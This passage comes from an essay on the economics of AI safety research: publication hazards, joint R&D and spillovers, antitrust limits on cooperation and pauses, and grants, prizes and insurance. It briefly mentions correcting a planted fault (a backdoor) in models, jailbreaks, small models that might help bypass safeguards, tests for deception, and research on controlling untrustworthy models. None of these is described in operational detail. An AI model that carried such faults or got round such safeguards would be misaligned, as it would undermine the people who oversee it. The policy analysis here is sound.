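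It is uncertain whether those methods would carry over to the larger models. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, a correction developed on a model with 0.5 billion parameters cut a planted fault's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5% in a model six times larger. But the proposed small models would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the ones companies sell. The proposal also includes a security check before release, since a small model might help people find ways around the large model's safeguards.

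### Results that are unsafe to publish

Some safety results would help attackers, such as the details of a filter for dangerous requests, a reliable new jailbreak, or the questions in a test of weapons knowledge. Suppose that publishing a company's filter would save competitors $20 million but add a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, so the company should not publish. If sharing the filter privately with competitors lowers the added chance to one in 10,000, the expected harm falls to $5 million and sharing is worthwhile.

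Sharing findings that make models more capable raises a different problem, because it may speed up the race to build advanced AI. A company can sometimes withhold those findings and still share its safety work by publishing a test's results without the training method that produced the model.

Secrecy also has lasting costs. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, and it lifted the orders all at once when the war ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) found that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But firms that received many orders moved their patenting to other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Later patents were also less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for a long time.

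A rule against publishing in some area of safety research could likewise push researchers out of that area, especially those whose careers depend on publishing. Sharing results privately, with a dated record of who found them, might reduce this loss. Kadowaki and Nagaoka (2024), in *Early Disclosure and Patent Value*, point out that early publication helps inventors by establishing that they came first. A trusted archive could establish this for researchers whose results stay confidential.

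### When joint research raises effort

Disclosure spreads results after somebody has paid for the work, whereas in joint research companies decide together how much work to do. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin analysed joint research in a 1988 paper, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. In their model, two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete for customers. If one firm's research lowers its own cost per unit by x dollars, its rival's cost per unit falls by βx, where β is the spillover.

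One firm's research makes it a stronger competitor, but it also lowers its rival's cost. Suppose the price of their product falls by $1 for every extra unit the two firms sell. If the research lowers the first firm's cost by $1, the rival sells a third of a unit less. If it also lowers the rival's cost by β dollars, the rival sells 2β/3 units more. The rival therefore gains if β is above one half and loses if β is below it.

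Only firms that decide together take this effect into account, so cooperation raises research when β is above one half and lowers it when β is below one half.

Suppose also that a unit costs $100 to make before any research, that nobody would pay more than $200 for it, and that lowering the cost by x dollars takes x² dollars of research. The amount by which each firm's own research lowers its cost is then

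separately: x = 100(2 − β)/(9 − (2 − β)(1 + β))

jointly: x = 100(1 + β)/(9 − (1 + β)²).

| Spillover (β) | Cost reduction, deciding separately | Cost reduction, deciding jointly | Price, deciding separately | Price, deciding jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $28.6 | $12.5 | $114 | $125 |
| 0.5 | $22.2 | $22.2 | $111 | $111 |
| 1 | $14.3 | $40.0 | $114 | $80 |

Two firms that decide their research jointly do less of it than they would separately when no results spill over, because each unit of research mainly takes customers from the other firm. Customers pay more as a result. If all results spill over, cooperation ends the free riding and customers pay much less. Firms that keep their results secret can get the same benefit if they agree to share everything as well as to decide jointly, which would raise the cost reduction from $28.6 to $40.

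The threshold of one half depends on how much each firm's research hurts its competitors. If a safety method prevents an accident that would have damaged the whole industry, it helps competitors even when they cannot copy it, so joint decisions can raise spending at a lower β. But research on making a product follow instructions wins customers from competitors, so two companies that agreed on a joint budget for it but kept their results separate might both spend less.

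Joint research can also reduce the number of independent approaches and checks. Companies could limit this loss by sharing tools, data and incident reports while still designing their own tests.

### What competition law allows

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to do less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how American law would treat cooperation between AI companies. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most other agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

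Felstead thinks that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety tests would probably survive a legal challenge. Exchanging release dates or pricing plans would be much riskier, as would agreeing that one company will serve businesses and the other consumers.

An agreement to pause development is the hardest to defend under competition law, because it restricts output. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a conditional pause, but a contract between the companies to carry it out could be illegal, whatever its purpose. If each company instead promised an independent auditor that it would pause whenever any company's model failed a test, the companies would have a better, though still uncertain, argument for being judged under the rule of reason. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, and a pause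 required by law would not violate competition law.

A 1984 law, which Congress extended in 1993, already protects much joint research. Courts must judge such research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual harm rather than three times that amount. The law does not cover agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception for temporary pauses in response to specific dangers, with outside review. He also supports a draft exemption for exchanging information about serious AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share warnings of cyberattacks.

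Regulators could act sooner by issuing guidance. In December 2024, they withdrew guidelines that had protected some joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. But new guidance would not stop private companies from suing.

There is little evidence that competition law is holding back safety work. Anthropic asked the American government for clearer guidance in 2024, which shows that it saw a problem, but nobody has shown how many projects legal worries prevented. Companies may also use the law as an excuse not to share work they would rather keep to themselves. Clearer rules would take little effort and would remove that excuse, but they would not give companies a new reason to help their competitors.

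### What companies have shared

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. This gave each company a check designed by people who had not built its models. Felstead notes that the exercise left out unreleased models, for which a warning would have been most useful.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement for members to share information voluntarily. The Forum also supports outside research through a safety fund. Few details of how members share information are public, so we cannot tell how much duplication the agreement prevents.

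The break-ins of 2026 led companies to share more information, mostly through published reports, such as the OpenAI disclosure that helped Anthropic find its own earlier incidents. Publishing required no agreement between the companies, so it carried little legal risk. But the reports came only after the damage, and a private exchange of near misses might have warned Anthropic sooner.

In these cases, companies shared tests and warnings they already had. They did not set a common research budget, so the cases are closer to disclosure than to joint research as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin described it. The economic case for joint decisions about safety spending is therefore largely untested among AI companies.

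### Grants, prizes and insurance

Outside money can pay for research that no company has enough reason to fund. A grant pays a team before it succeeds, while a prize pays only whoever succeeds first.

Suppose again that a result is worth $100 million, and that each team costs $5 million to set up and has an arrival rate of 0.5 a year. The winner's only reward is a prize. The best number of teams is two with a distant deadline (ρ = 0.1) and four with a deadline about a year away (ρ = 1). The table shows how many teams would enter for different prizes.

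| Prize | Teams that enter, distant deadline | Teams that enter, near deadline |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 2 | 0 |
| $32 million | 6 | 4 |
| $100 million | 19 | 18 |

A prize equal to the full value of the result would recreate the wasteful race described earlier. The right prize is much smaller, but the funder must know the cost, the chance of success and the deadline to set it. With a distant deadline, the $12 million prize would cost an expected $10.9 million in today's money, compared with $10 million for two grants. In return, the funder does not have to choose the teams or pay for failures.

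Prizes work best when everybody can recognise success. A prize for reducing deception would need a test that contestants could not pass by training for it, and designing such a test is often the hardest part of the research. Contestants also have little reason to report failed attempts. Grants suit questions whose answers nobody can describe in advance, and they can pay for replications and reports of failure. However, they depend on the funder's judgement of people and topics.

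Insurers offer another source of money. Suppose a $20 million project would reduce expected claims by $6 million at each of five AI companies. No company would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $30 million. If each company had a different insurer, none of the insurers would pay either.

This is the case for the jointly owned insurer that Trout proposes. He does not expect one to form unless the law requires companies to buy insurance. He would also bar a company from meeting that requirement with an insurer it owns alone, which would have little reason to fund research for competitors.

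Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays part of the cost of an accident. Trout describes insurers that funded safety research and enforced good practice, but critics have found other insurers that charged too little to win customers or helped customers hide information. Insurers also have no financial reason to prevent losses above the most they would have to pay, so even a well-designed scheme would leave research on the largest catastrophes to other funders.

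### Where a grant adds most

The race formula shows what a funder gets by paying $5 million for one more team. With a deadline about a year away, companies will join the search until another team would lose money. The last two columns of the table below show how much the grant adds if the companies have already committed, and if one of them can still drop out in response.

| Value of result to everyone | Share the discoverer captures (g) | Company teams | Grant adds, companies committed | Grant adds, one company drops out |
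|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1/10 | 0 | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
| $20 million | 1/10 | 0 | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |
| $100 million | 1/3 | 4 | $4.8 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | 1/30 | 4 | $47.6 million | $0 |

The grant does the most good for its cost when the result is very valuable to society, a company could capture little of that value, and nobody else is searching for it. In the third row, the grant adds less value than it costs, even if every company keeps searching. In the fourth row, the grant is worth making only if the companies do not drop out, so the funder needs to know how they would respond.

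The value of funding another team depends more on how close other teams are to finishing than on how many there are. If only one company is working on the $100 million result, but it expects to finish in about two months (an arrival rate of 6 per year), a funded team adds only about $1 million, much less than it would add alongside four ordinary teams. Before making a large grant, a funder could therefore save a lot of money by asking companies privately what they have nearly finished.

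A problem may also be neglected because it is too hard. If the funded team's arrival rate is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the team adds $4.8 million by working alone on the $100 million result, slightly less than the team costs. A funder should ask experts why nobody is working on the problem, and can start with a small grant to find out whether progress is possible.

The calculation also assumes that the grant creates a new team. If the team hires its researchers from other safety groups, the funder should subtract the work those researchers would have done there. Over a year or two, when experienced researchers are scarce, training new ones may add more than funding another large project.

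### When to fund work that companies also do

These rules undervalue some research on topics that companies already study. A test of a company's model is more valuable when the tester does not depend on that company for money, and an outside team with a long-term grant can report an unwelcome result without risking its funding. This independence is weaker when the team needs the company's permission to study an unreleased model, because the company can withdraw that permission.

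When companies will not start research until an incident forces them to, a grant can be justified because it gets the work done sooner, as with the early outside research on controlling untrustworthy models. That speedup is the grant's only value, so it makes sense to fund early work and stop when the companies catch up.

Making results public may be the strongest reason to duplicate company research. Suppose four companies are working in secret on the $1 billion result in the last row of the table. A fifth of its value, $200 million, would go to smaller companies, universities and regulators that can use the result only if somebody publishes it. A funded team that works until it succeeds and then publishes adds $67 million in expected value for those users, even if one company drops out when the team starts and even if the team finishes last.

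That benefit disappears if the team keeps its method private or sells it to one company, so the grant should require prompt publication unless the result is dangerous. It also disappears if a company would have published its own version anyway. A funder could sometimes get the same benefit more cheaply by paying a company to document and release a tool it has already built.
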